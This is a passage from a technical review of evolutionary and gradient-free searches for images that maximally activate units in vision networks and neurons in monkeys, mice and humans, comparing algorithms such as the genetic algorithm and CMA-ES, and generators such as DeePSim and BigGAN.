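| Best of 10,000 random photographs | 30.67 | 0.76 |
| Best photograph in ImageNet | 40.55 | 1.00 |
| Evolved image | 72.42 | 1.79 |

The activation levelled off at around generation 300, after about 6,000 images. Going from 10,000 photographs to 1,431,167 raised the best activation by 9.88, or about 4.6 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, matching the evolved image's activation of 72 would take more than ten trillion photographs. This is a crude estimate from two points, and it assumes that some photograph could reach 72. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found similarly slow growth when they searched up to 30 million natural images for ones that strongly activate a computer model of a neuron in the monkey's V4.

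In 26 of the 28 layers, evolved images typically activated units more strongly than both the best of 10,000 random photographs and the best photograph in ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where evolved images had no significant advantage over even the random sample. Of the positive results, the early layer of Inception-v4 was the least convincing. Early layers of the other networks didn't have this problem, so it seems specific to the Inception family rather than to early layers in general. Without a large reference set, someone running the search on units in those two layers would not have known that random photographs did about as well.

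CaffeNet is the easiest target for this generator because the generator learned to invert one of CaffeNet's layers. The other networks and PlacesCNN are fairer tests. In PlacesCNN, the search found super stimuli for units in all four layers, even though the generator had learned from ImageNet's photographs of objects.

Physiologists usually show pictures from a handful of categories. The random sample was more varied, which made it a harder baseline to beat in the later layers. When Xiao and Kreiman drew their photographs from only ten ImageNet categories, the best activations in those layers were lower than with fully random sampling.

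They also built a few artificial units whose preferences they knew exactly. One preferred horizontal patterns in the centre of the picture and vertical patterns around it, and the search recovered both preferences. Others responded to a pattern in the centre and were inhibited by the same pattern in a surrounding ring, and the images evolved for these stayed inside the central region and matched its size. These units are far simpler than those deep in a classifier, but the search's results on them can be checked against a known answer.

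These results depend on a kind of access that outsiders often lack. The goldfish activations are raw scores, taken before the classifier applies the softmax function, which turns the raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that a class can have a high probability without a high raw score if all the other classes have low scores. Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so if a photograph already gets a goldfish probability of 0.99, no evolved image can have a relative activation above about 1.01, however high its raw score. A searcher who sees the probabilities of several labels can partly get around this, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw scores.

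### What a random start leaves unfound

A search that starts from random textures may stop at a local optimum, even if a very different image would activate the unit more strongly. Xiao and Kreiman repeated each search from ten other random starting sets and found that the final activation varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation). The resulting images were similar but not identical. This consistency doesn't rule out a local optimum, because random textures are all much alike as starting points and may all lead to the same kind of image.

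They therefore also started from photographs. For each unit in four layers of CaffeNet, they took the 20 photographs that activated it least, 20 from the middle of the ranking and the 20 that activated it most, and used each set as a first generation. This required converting the photographs into vectors, which they did in two ways, by optimisation and by inversion. The table shows how much the final relative activation rose, on average, with each step from worst to middle to best.

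| CaffeNet layer | Gain per step, optimisation | Gain per step, inversion |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 (early) | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| conv4 (middle) | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| fc6 (late) | 0.047 | 0.241 |
| fc8 (output) | 0.056 | 0.353 |

The gains were statistically significant in every layer except conv2. In the output layer, a good starting point led to images that activated the units considerably more strongly, at least with vectors made by inversion.

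Xiao and Kreiman suspect that deeper units are more selective and so harder to optimise. Gondur and colleagues provide some support for this with measurements of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. They measured the skewness of each unit's responses to natural images, which is close to zero when responses are spread evenly around the average and large when a few images produce responses far above the rest. The median was 0.99 in an early layer, 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one, so most images give a search very little information about a late unit.

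Good starting photographs are of limited use for finding a rare feature. In a ranking of 1.4 million photographs, starting from the middle or the bottom worked no better than starting from random vectors. Only photographs from the very top helped, and a person who has those has already learned a good deal about the feature by browsing.

In the same paper, the researchers also took two images evolved for the same unit from different random starts and generated a series of blends by moving in a straight line from one image's vector to the other's. The blends still activated the units much more than most photographs did, but in fc6 and fc8 the midpoint image activated them less than either of the two evolved images.

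The simplest explanation is that the two images sit on separate peaks with a dip between them. But they could also lie on one curved ridge, where activation would drop along a straight line between them but stay high along a curved path. Xiao and Kreiman leave both possibilities open. Deciding between them would require searching for a path between the images along which the activation never drops. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) addresses the related problem of mapping a unit's invariances without gradients.

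Separate peaks could make a hidden feature hard to find. Suppose a goldfish unit also responded strongly to a symbol that almost never appears in photographs. Ten searches from random textures might all drift towards orange shapes, because those raise the score a little from the start, and none would come near the symbol. We could not infer from their agreement whether the symbol's peak exists.

### Face-like images from a network that has learned nothing

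In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) used XDream to study units in an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They were addressing a disagreement among neuroscientists about whether face neurons need visual experience to develop.

They first showed the network grey photographs of faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, along with scrambled faces, and looked for units in its fifth layer that responded significantly more to faces than to anything else. A random network had an average of about 250 such units out of 43,264, compared with the roughly 43 expected by chance at the statistical threshold they used. The units also preferred faces in four other sets of pictures that had not been used to select them.

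The team then evolved images for 465 such units over 100 generations. The evolved images activated the units more than photographs of faces did, and appeared to have a face-like layout. The team measured this by correlating each image, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces from the first step. Images evolved for face units correlated more strongly with the faces than images evolved for units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs. But the groups overlapped considerably. The effect size in the weakest comparison was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap.

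The photographs had already revealed the units' preference for faces. The search could add a picture of the layout that the units respond to, but the image prior may well have shaped that picture, because the generator had learned from photographs that include faces. Baek and colleagues also built preferred images by reverse correlation, a method that shows a unit thousands of blurred bright and dark spots and adds them up, weighting each by the unit's response to it. The images for face units again resembled faces more than those for other units did. Because the spots contain no faces, this result is better evidence about the units than the XDream images are.

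The untrained units responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, whereas the monkey neurons in the work on illusory faces kept much of their preference when the experimenters shuffled the parts of a picture. A unit with random weights may happen to match a coarse arrangement of light and dark patches, which shuffling destroys.

A unit whose evolved image looks like a face may be one the network relies on to detect faces, or one that prefers them by accident. An untrained network has no task, so it can't be using its face-preferring units to detect faces. Even so, a simple classifier that received only the 465 units' responses could tell faces from other objects about as well as one that received all 43,264. Training the network on ImageNet pictures with recognisable faces removed weakened the units' preference for faces, and training it on ImageNet with extra faces added strengthened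 that preference.

### What the best input leaves out

Xiao and Kreiman warn that an optimal stimulus mixes together the features that raise a unit's response, the changes that don't affect it, and its dependence on context, which an explanation of the unit should separate. They recommend using the image to form a hypothesis and then testing it with further experiments. They also note that a search produces thousands of related images with responses from weak to strong, and that these may be more informative than the optimal image alone.

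Gondur and colleagues measured how much information about a unit's behavior is missing from the inputs that activate it most. They trained small networks to imitate 219 units of ResNet50, each on 2,000 natural images and the unit's responses to them, and then tested the networks' predictions on new images. Training on the images that activated a unit most gave better predictions than training on random images. Training on a combination of the most and least activating images improved the predictions substantially further.

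A unit that detects dogs illustrates the reason. An imitator trained only on pictures of dogs learns small differences between breeds but never learns that cats and aeroplanes do not activate the unit. Gondur and colleagues also tried training on images synthesised with gradients, this time for their models of V4 neurons, but these images were poor training material. They think such images are too unlike natural ones and too similar to one another.

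An evolutionary search can also look for the images that activate a unit least, by reversing the sign of the score. This works poorly for many classifier units because a common processing step called a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so once an image produces zero, no other image can activate the unit less.

### Searches on more recent vision models

Some neuroscientists still use the search almost in its original form, but run it on models of the brain. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* fitted a weighted sum of activations from a late layer of EmoNet, a vision network, to brain scans of the human amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. An evolutionary search then looked for images that maximised this sum. The search works the same way even though the unit is a direction in the network's activations rather than a single neuron.

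*In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* evolved images that made the predicted responses of V1 and V4 rise together or move apart. Its procedure also favoured images with small compressed file sizes, since simple pictures compress well. This discourages the generator from adding unnecessary scenery and would be a sensible addition to searches on classifiers. *NEvo* (2026) extends the approach to video by evolving written descriptions of scenes, movements and events. It cautions that the results may reflect errors in the brain model as well as the brain's preferences.

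Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, have been harder to interpret than older networks. Zhu and Cangelosi used gradients to synthesise images for three convolutional networks and for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, and the transformer's images were more diffuse. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) train a latent space in which strongly and weakly activating images fall into separate regions, so they don't need a new search for each image. For a unit in SimCLR, a convolutional network, their method produced green plants and insects, consistent with the photographs that activate the unit most. For a transformer unit, it raised the activation, but the concept remained unclear. With one example of each, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the choice of unit explains the difference.

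*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of an outsider with a closed model. It searches for what activates a class in ResNet50 or ViT-B/16 using only the probability that the classifier returns. The search varies a written prompt of at most 20 words instead of a vector, and a diffusion model (a current type of image generator) turns the prompt into a picture. One language model suggests an edit based on how the score has changed, and another rewrites the prompt. *DEXTER* (2025), an earlier method from the same group, also searched for prompts but needed gradients from the classifier.

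The search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object" and runs for up to 1,000 steps. It ends early if the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the target class, so it isn't designed to find the strongest possible input. It also keeps a list of the most successful prompts and tests each of their words by generating a picture from that word alone. In a trial on ten classes, removing this list cut the similarity between the resulting words and the class name from 0.90 to 0.50.

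Across 30 ImageNet classes, the similarity was 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for the transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. CLIPDissect, a method that uses the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 for ResNet50 and 0.27 for the transformer.

The more interesting results are the words that don't match the label. Water, waves and sea animals activated ResNet50's "snorkel" class without any snorkel. The transformer's "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible, and its "library" class responded to classrooms. These are hidden features that could cause errors. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers checked them with heat maps that require gradients, which an outsider would not have. Carnemolla and colleagues also argue that a low similarity score may reveal a bias in the classifier rather than a failure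 of the search. That may be true, but it means that a low score isn't clear evidence against their method.

A more persuasive test, because the answer is known, uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures designed so that a classifier can learn to judge birds by their background. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the search found "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The team used such words to sort the training pictures and retrain the classifier. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% achieved using the true groups.

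The newer method, which searches in words, did poorly on howler monkeys, apparently because the classifier relies on textures of dense foliage that are hard to describe. XDream searches in vectors, so its generator can draw a texture that has no name. Each step of the newer search also takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run of 1,000 steps takes about four hours for one class.

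Other researchers have stopped maximising a single score. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes an attribute a model might rely on, such as a corporate setting when it recognises suits, and compares the model's scores on images with and without it. If some images outside offices score highly, the agent revises its hypothesis and tests again. This method includes the check on new inputs that activation maximisation omits, but the agent can test only the attributes it proposes, much as physiologists who chose pictures by hand could test only what they thought of.

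## Which search algorithm works, and where in the latent space it can go

An evolutionary search can run without anyone proposing an attribute, but it needs a rule for using the scores of one batch to produce the vectors of the next. That rule affects how strongly the search can activate the unit in the time available and which parts of the latent space it reaches.

### The genetic algorithm and CMA-ES

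The main alternative to XDream's genetic algorithm is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In every generation, CMA-ES samples a new batch of vectors from a probability distribution over the latent space, rather than breeding them from pairs of parents. Hansen (2016) sets out the steps in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*.

1. Sample around a mean. Each new vector is z = m + σy, where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the step size and y is a random vector from a bell-shaped distribution. A covariance matrix, C, sets the shape of that distribution. At the start, C makes the cloud equally wide in every direction.
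2. Rank the vectors by their scores.
3. Move the mean. The new m is a weighted average of the best half of the batch, and the top vector gets the largest weight.
4. Adapt the step. If recent moves of the mean point in similar directions, σ increases, because fewer and longer steps would cover the same distance. If the moves cancel each other out, σ decreases.
5. Adapt the shape. C changes so that the cloud stretches along the directions in which good vectors lay.

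A latent space with two dimensions instead of 4,096 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a unit's activation is 40 minus the squared distance from the point (4, 3), which is hidden from the search algorithm. The search starts at (0, 0), where the activation is 15, with a step size of 1. Hansen's default batch in two dimensions has six vectors, and the three with the highest activations determine the new mean. The table shows one possible batch. Its last column gives each vector's chance of becoming a parent under XDream's genetic algorithm, using the weighting formula and default selectivity given earlier.

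| Vector | Activation | Weight in the new CMA-ES mean | Chance per draw in the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 27.50 | 0.637 | 53% |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 25.50 | 0.285 | 35% |
| (1.0, −0.5) | 18.75 | 0.078 | 9% |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 13.50 | 0 | 3% |
| (0.0, −1.5) | 3.75 | 0 | 0.4% |
| (−1.0, −0.5) | 2.75 | 0 | 0.3% |

The first number of the new mean is 0.637 × 1.5 + 0.285 × 0.5 + 0.078 × 1.0, or about 1.18. The same weights give 0.71 for the second number. The activation is 26.8 at the new mean, (1.18, 0.71), compared with 15 at the old mean.

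The mean has moved a distance of 1.37. CMA-ES multiplies this by a constant, here 1.19, that corrects for the averaging, and gets a path length of 1.63. If the ranking had been random, the expected length would have been 1.25. The rule for the new step size is

σ_new = σ × exp[0.309 × (1.63/1.25 − 1)]

where 0.309 comes from Hansen's default settings for two dimensions. The result is about 1.10, so the next cloud is centred on (1.18, 0.71) and is 10% wider.

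The genetic algorithm would most often pair the top two vectors and take one number from each. Before the random noise, the child is either (1.5, 1.5), with an activation of 31.5, which is better than both parents, or (0.5, 0.5), with an activation of 21.5, which is worse than both. CMA-ES averages the good vectors instead, which gives a less extreme result but also reduces the effect of any vector that scored well by luck.

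CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so replacing every score with its logarithm would not change the search, whereas in the genetic algorithm it would change each candidate's chance of being chosen as a parent. If all the scores in a batch are equal, Hansen advises reconsidering how the score is defined. He also warns that the search can end at a local optimum even though the step-size rule prevents the cloud from shrinking too early, and he recommends restarting with larger batches.

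### Three algorithms, with and without noise

Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two others on classifier units. Finite-difference gradient descent estimates the slope from the scores of nearby vectors and moves uphill. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a relative of CMA-ES, samples vectors from a distribution and shifts that distribution in the direction that should raise the average score. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2 and in CaffeNet's fc6 and fc8 layers, but worse in CaffeNet's earlier conv2 and conv4 layers.

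Real neurons are noisy, so the researchers also replaced each activation with a random spike count, drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean depended on the activation. They set the scale so that the activation expected from the best of 2,500 photographs produced about 20 spikes. With this noise, the slope-estimating method did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers and often failed to find an image that strongly activated the unit. NES roughly matched the genetic algorithm in the two output layers and did worse in the other three.

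Noise is very damaging to a method that compares neighbours. Suppose a small change to the vector raises the expected count from 20 spikes to 21. The difference between two single counts has a standard deviation of about 6.4 spikes, so one comparison gives almost no evidence of which vector is better. Reducing that standard deviation to one spike would take about 40 presentations of each picture. The genetic algorithm compares pictures that differ much more, so more of the differences in score are real.

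Noise also made the genetic algorithm perform worse. It still found super stimuli for units in conv4 and fc6, but its images for fc8 units were not significantly better than random photographs. Even with the count for a good photograph lowered to five spikes, it found super stimuli for about half of the units in every tested layer except fc8.

### Twelve algorithms and 3,000 images

Xiao and Kreiman gave each search 10,000 images, but a monkey session usually allows only 1,000 to 3,000, in 20 to 40 minutes. In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, Wang and Ponce (2022) therefore compared 12 gradient-free algorithms with a limit of 3,000 evaluations each. They used units from five layers of AlexNet and five layers of a ResNet50. The ResNet50 had been trained to resist adversarial images, which made it harder for a search to score well with artefacts.

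Each score is a fraction of the highest that any algorithm reached for the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.699, and DiagonalCMA, a simplified version that adapts the cloud's width only along each axis, averaged 0.677. The next best of the 12 scored about 0.35. Random search, which samples vectors and keeps the best, scored 0.139, and particle swarm optimisation, a well-known method, did no better.

A score of 1 here means the best result in the benchmark. These scores are not relative activations, because the comparison includes no photographs. All the algorithms ran with their default settings, so the ranking partly reflects how well those defaults suit 4,096 dimensions. This round also recorded the noisy scores, so an image could count as strong because of a lucky reading.

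A second round fixed the last problem by measuring the noise-free activation of the images found. It included the genetic algorithm with the settings from the 2019 monkey experiments. Across 70 AlexNet units, CMA-ES scored about 66% higher than the genetic algorithm. The advantage was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level, where the standard deviation of the noise was half the response.

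Wang and Ponce then tested a faster variant, CholeskyCMA, against the genetic algorithm on neurons in two monkeys. They mixed the two algorithms' pictures in the same session so that a drifting electrode would affect both equally. They left out two of the 14 experiments because neither algorithm raised the firing rate significantly. In the other 12, the final pictures from CholeskyCMA produced 44% more firing on average than those from the genetic algorithm. This gain is close to the one for classifier units at the highest noise level, which suggests that such units are a useful stand-in for neurons when choosing an algorithm.

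This seems to contradict Xiao and Kreiman, who concluded that the genetic algorithm consistently works well and that XDream's design is close to a local optimum. But they did not test CMA-ES, and their searches used more than three times as many images, which gives a slow algorithm time to catch up. They also simulated Poisson noise, which gives a typical error of 22% for an image that should produce 20 spikes and 71% for one that should produce two. This makes it especially hard to rank the images at the start of a search, which evoke weak responses. Wang and Ponce instead used the same percentage error for strong and weak responses. For a short session, Wang and Ponce's result on real neurons is more relevant.

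### Deep layers and noisy units

The table gives average scores from the second round. Scores are lower in the later layers of AlexNet, and noise lowers them further. Wang and Ponce later designed SphereCMA from what they learned about CMA-ES.

| Layer | Noise | Genetic algorithm | CMA-ES | SphereCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 (early) | none | 0.525 | 0.770 | 0.901 |
| conv2 (early) | 50% | 0.406 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
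| fc6 (late) | none | 0.244 | 0.577 | 0.766 |
| fc6 (late) | 50% | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.259 |
| fc8 (output) | none | 0.308 | 0.733 | 0.865 |
| fc8 (output) | 50% | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

In fc8, noise cuts CMA-ES's score by more than half. Noisy runs average 0.319, or about a third of the activation that the best run reached for the same unit. So if a single search on a noisy, highly selective neuron finds only an image that activates it weakly, the neuron may still have a strong preferred stimulus.

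To see why deep units are harder to optimize, Wang and Ponce measured how sharply the activation curves in different directions around the peaks their searches found. Units in the first layers were sensitive to only a few directions, so a search could reach a high activation by finding the right position along those few. Units in the last layers were sensitive to hundreds or thousands of directions, so a search had to find the right position along all of them together.

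The step-size rule adjusts the step according to whether recent moves point in similar directions. Hansen also notes that it fails to find a nearly optimal step on very noisy functions.

### Why CMA-ES works

The covariance matrix, which gives CMA-ES part of its name, did almost nothing to steer the search. After a full run with CholeskyCMA, the variance of the cloud in its widest direction was only 1.000175 times the variance in its narrowest. For the original CMA-ES, the ratio was 1.0027. *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, an online summary of the work, says the researchers first hypothesized that the matrix learns to steer the search.

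The original CMA-ES cloud stayed nearly round because Hansen's default settings make learning very slow in high dimensions. An n-dimensional covariance matrix contains about n²/2 separate numbers, and learning them from a few scores is unreliable, so the learning rate falls roughly as 2/n². The main learning rate is 0.155 per generation in the two-dimensional example but about 0.00000012 in 4,096 dimensions, and a monkey experiment lasts at most about 80 generations. DiagonalCMA has fewer numbers to learn and can learn faster, but its cloud also stayed nearly round, with a ratio of 1.12. It did better than the original in early layers and worse in deep layers without noise.

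The search is therefore close to a random walk with a slight uphill bias. Wang and Ponce compared real searches with searches in which the scores were pure noise, and the paths had nearly the same overall shape. The final mean vector had an average length of 394.8 in searches on AlexNet units and 391.0 in the noise-driven searches, so most of the distance a search covers does not depend on the unit.

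The useful part of the movement happens in a small set of directions. From earlier measurements of this generator, Wang and Ponce had a matrix H that describes how much the image changes when the vector moves. For a small step in the direction v, the amount of change depends on

vᵀHv

The eigenvectors of H are directions at right angles to one another, and each has a large eigenvalue if moving along it visibly changes the image. A few directions change the image a great deal. The direction with the thousandth-largest eigenvalue barely changes it over the range the researchers tested, so about three-quarters of the 4,096 directions have very little visible effect.

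The searches on AlexNet units moved furthest along the directions that change the image most. Over the top 800 directions, the average distance travelled correlated at 0.738 with the logarithm of each direction's eigenvalue. For 264 searches on monkey neurons, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.319. Noise-driven searches from the same starting pictures gave about 0.2, so the starting pictures explain some of the correlation found for neurons.

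This pattern follows from the chain rule. The slope of the activation along a direction depends on how much the direction changes the image and how much the unit responds to that change. If J describes how the image changes with the vector, and H = JᵀJ, then

|slope along v| ≤ ‖∇f‖ × √(vᵀHv)

where ∇f is the unit's sensitivity to changes in the image. If one direction has an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller than another, the highest slope possible along it is 100 times lower.

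A search will therefore tend to miss features that the generator expresses only faintly. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to fine diagonal scratches, but no small move in the latent space adds more than a trace of them. That trace might raise the expected response by a tenth of a spike, while random variation is several spikes. The ranking of images then depends on luck, and the search is likely to miss the scratches. Their absence from the final image would not show that the neuron doesn't respond to them.

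The search can still increase the activation when the unit is extremely sensitive to a change that people hardly notice, because the first factor in the formula is then large enough to compensate for the second. An adversarial artefact can appear in the same way in an image from a generator whose changes are mostly visible.

### Steps that shrink in angle

Wang and Ponce found that the shape of this latent space also helps explain the algorithm's success. Doubling a vector mostly raises the picture's contrast without changing its content. The angle between two vectors is therefore a better guide to how different their pictures look than the straight-line distance is.

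As a search proceeds, the mean vector gets longer, so a step of the same length changes its direction less. The spread of the sampled vectors fell only from 3.0 to 2.31 and stopped falling after about 25 generations, but the average angle between vectors in the same batch kept falling, from 90 degrees to 29. The search therefore starts with very different pictures and ends with variations on one picture, even though no rule specifies this.

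SphereCMA is based on these findings. It keeps every vector at a length of 300, which ensures high contrast from the start, and doesn't use a covariance matrix. In each generation, it moves the centre along the surface of the sphere towards the weighted average of the best vectors, travelling 1.5 times the distance to that average. It then samples new vectors, all at the same angle from the centre. This angle shrinks between generations on a preset schedule.

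Across all layers and noise levels, SphereCMA scored about 7% higher than CholeskyCMA. Without noise it was the best algorithm tested, but with noise it had no advantage, and at the highest noise level DiagonalCMA beat it. A different schedule for shrinking the angle lowered SphereCMA's average score from 0.596 to 0.546, slightly below the original CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce had tuned both schedules beforehand, so the result supports their account of why CMA-ES works but doesn't guarantee a gain on a new kind of unit.

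They also warn that the spherical geometry is specific to this generator. In BigGAN and StyleGAN, two later generators, lengthening the vector also changes the picture's content. An ordinary CMA-ES search lengthens vectors through its random steps alone, so with those generators it would favour whatever long vectors depict.

A search that wanders can also reach vectors unlike any used in the generator's training. Rose and colleagues consider this an advantage because such vectors can produce contours, spots and textures that don't form any particular object. The search can then find features that photographs lack, but it is harder to know whether the unit's ordinary inputs ever contain them.

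### Fitting a substitute model

The main alternative to searching on the unit itself is to fit a model to the unit's responses and follow the model's gradients, which Ponce and colleagues also tried. Xiao and Kreiman compare this with research on attacking closed classifiers, where an attacker can either query the target directly or train a substitute and attack that. Once trained, the substitute can score any number of images without further queries to the target.

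The most thorough test on neurons is *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), in which Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, while recording more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses. The network had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each neuron, and it accounted for eye movements, pupil size and running.

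They then chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, they started from a random image and followed the model's gradient to the image with the highest predicted response. Over the next few days, they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons.

The images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, although textbooks describe cells in this area as detectors of simple oriented edges. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more to the synthesised image than to the best striped patch for that neuron, and the difference was statistically significant for 93 of them. The synthesised image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to match its size and position, in 114 neurons, though only 52 of those differences were significant. According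 to the model, just 0.04% of the photographs would produce more than three-quarters of the response to the synthesised image.

Whether fitting a model saves recording time depends on how many neurons one wants to study. Showing one mouse the photographs needed to fit the model took about 6,000 presentations, or roughly an hour and a half, and covered all the recorded neurons at once. Evolving a separate picture for each of 150 neurons, at 20 to 40 minutes each, would take 50 to 100 hours. For a single neuron, however, the evolutionary search needs fewer presentations and no model. Walker and Sinz consider direct searches particularly unsuitable for mapping all the image changes that don't affect a neuron's response, which would take many more presentations than finding one peak. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) studies these changes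 with the same procedure of recording responses, fitting a model and showing images back to the animal.

Brain imaging makes the difference in time larger, because a scanner takes seconds to register a response. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) describes a procedure that generates 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, scores them with a fitted model of the brain, and then uses gradients to adjust the generator's input vector within the highest-scoring categories. Showing the initial 100,000 images to a person at one per second would take nearly 28 hours.

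Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used no generator. They used the activations of Inception-v3 to predict brain scans that other researchers had recorded while people watched film clips. They then synthesised images for five visual regions from the fitted model and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region produced a higher response than the images made for the others. The difference was significant in three regions for one person but in only one region for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart also credit Bashivan and colleagues (2019) with earlier success in driving V4 neurons in monkeys, using a model built on a single network layer.

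The drawback is that following the gradient leads to the image with the highest predicted response, and that prediction may be high only because the model overestimates how strongly the neuron would respond. Walker and Sinz acknowledge that deep networks may not generalise well beyond the kinds of image they were trained on, and say that the predictions have to be confirmed in the brain. In their experiment, predicted and measured responses to the synthesised images had an average correlation of 0.68. That is encouraging, but they had selected the neurons partly because the model fitted them well.

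Showing the images to the neuron reveals overestimates but not underestimates, because an image that the model wrongly rates as weak is never shown. This may be why pictures designed with the model that Ponce and colleagues fitted drew weaker responses than those their search evolved. The problem is worst for a rare feature. If none of the 5,000 training photographs contains it, the model can't learn that the neuron responds to it. An evolutionary search gets its scores from the neuron itself, so it can find such a feature if the generator can draw it and some partial version already raises the response.

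An evolutionary search on a fitted model needs no gradients but is still subject to the model's errors. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* uses this method, with a first generation of 1,000 random vectors. Xiao and Kreiman propose combining the two approaches. One could find promising images with the model and use them as the first generation of a search on the real neuron. Given Xiao and Kreiman's results with different starting points, this would help only if those images already activated the neuron very strongly.

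## How the choice of generator changes what is found

The picture a search returns depends on both the generator and the unit, whichever algorithm runs the search. Most of the experiments described so far used one generator, so they could not separate the two influences. In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce used the firing of each recording site to guide two searches at once, each through a different generator.

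### DeePSim and BigGAN

DeePSim, the generator that Ponce and colleagues used for XDream, accepts vectors of 4,096 numbers, though about 500 directions in that space account for nearly all the visible variation. Its pictures look like textures, and most lack a complete, recognisable object. BigGAN accepts vectors of 256 numbers, half of which set the kind of object and half of which set details such as its pose and size. Its pictures look like photographs, and nearly all of them show a single object.

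The difference comes partly from training. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. DeePSim learned this too, but Rose and colleagues think that its additional training on a classifier's activations lets it produce a wider range of images.

BigGAN makes more realistic pictures than DeePSim but is much less flexible. Wang and Ponce measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from ImageNet photographs was about 10 for BigGAN's pictures, 43.6 for the photographs in COCO, another standard collection, and 197 for DeePSim's pictures. They then adjusted each generator's vector to reproduce 101 photographs as closely as possible. The median pixel correlation between original and copy was 0.89 for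 DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN, which often put a single person-like shape in the middle of the picture.

### One site, two searches

The recordings came from V1, V4 and posterior IT in two monkeys. Both searches used CMA-ES, with a much smaller step size for BigGAN. Pictures from the two generators appeared in random order so that any recording drift would affect both. Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired searches and kept 154, leaving out sessions that were unstable or too short. They counted a search as successful if firing in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

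| Area | Sessions | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

If the researchers had used only BigGAN, they would have had ten failed searches in V1 and might have blamed the neurons or the search algorithm. V1 neurons respond to small contours, and BigGAN probably can't change a contour in one place without changing the object it belongs to.

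Counting successes puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first pictures already excited the sites more than DeePSim's did, which left less room for improvement. But the final firing rates followed a similar pattern. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's final pictures produced more firing than BigGAN's. In the 61 posterior IT sessions where both searches raised the firing rate, the final pictures averaged 82.1% of the site's maximum for DeePSim and 82.0% for BigGAN. In those sessions, BigGAN took about 18 generations to achieve 80% of the increase, while DeePSim took about 22.

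These averages hide a difference in timing. In posterior IT, DeePSim's pictures produced more firing 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds onward. Scoring only the early spikes might therefore have led a search to favour textures, and scoring only the late ones to favour objects.

### Different pictures with a shared motif

The two final pictures for a site usually looked very different. At one site in posterior IT, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search ended with a bird-like creature on grass, and the creature's neck had a similar curved edge. The two pictures produced about the same amount of firing. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

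The site behind such a pair may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, and each search may have found the feature that its generator produces most easily. Or the site may respond to one local feature, such as a curved edge, which each generator puts in different surroundings. If so, the parts that affect firing should be more alike in these two pictures than in pictures evolved for different sites.

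Wang and Ponce looked for those parts with attribution masks. They fed every picture from a search into AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer divides a picture into a grid of 13 by 13 positions and describes the content at each one. For each position, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the site's firing from that description. The mask shows how well each regression predicted firing, so it is brightest where changes in the picture went along with changes in firing.

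For 84 pairs of searches steered by the same site, the median correlation between the DeePSim mask and the BigGAN mask was 0.13, compared with 0.004 for searches steered by different sites. The difference is statistically significant, but individual pairs ranged from −0.18 to 0.60. Two masks can also match just because the site's receptive field covers the same part of both pictures. In a related analysis of the regression weights inside the most predictive region, which depend on image content as well as location, the median correlation was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites.

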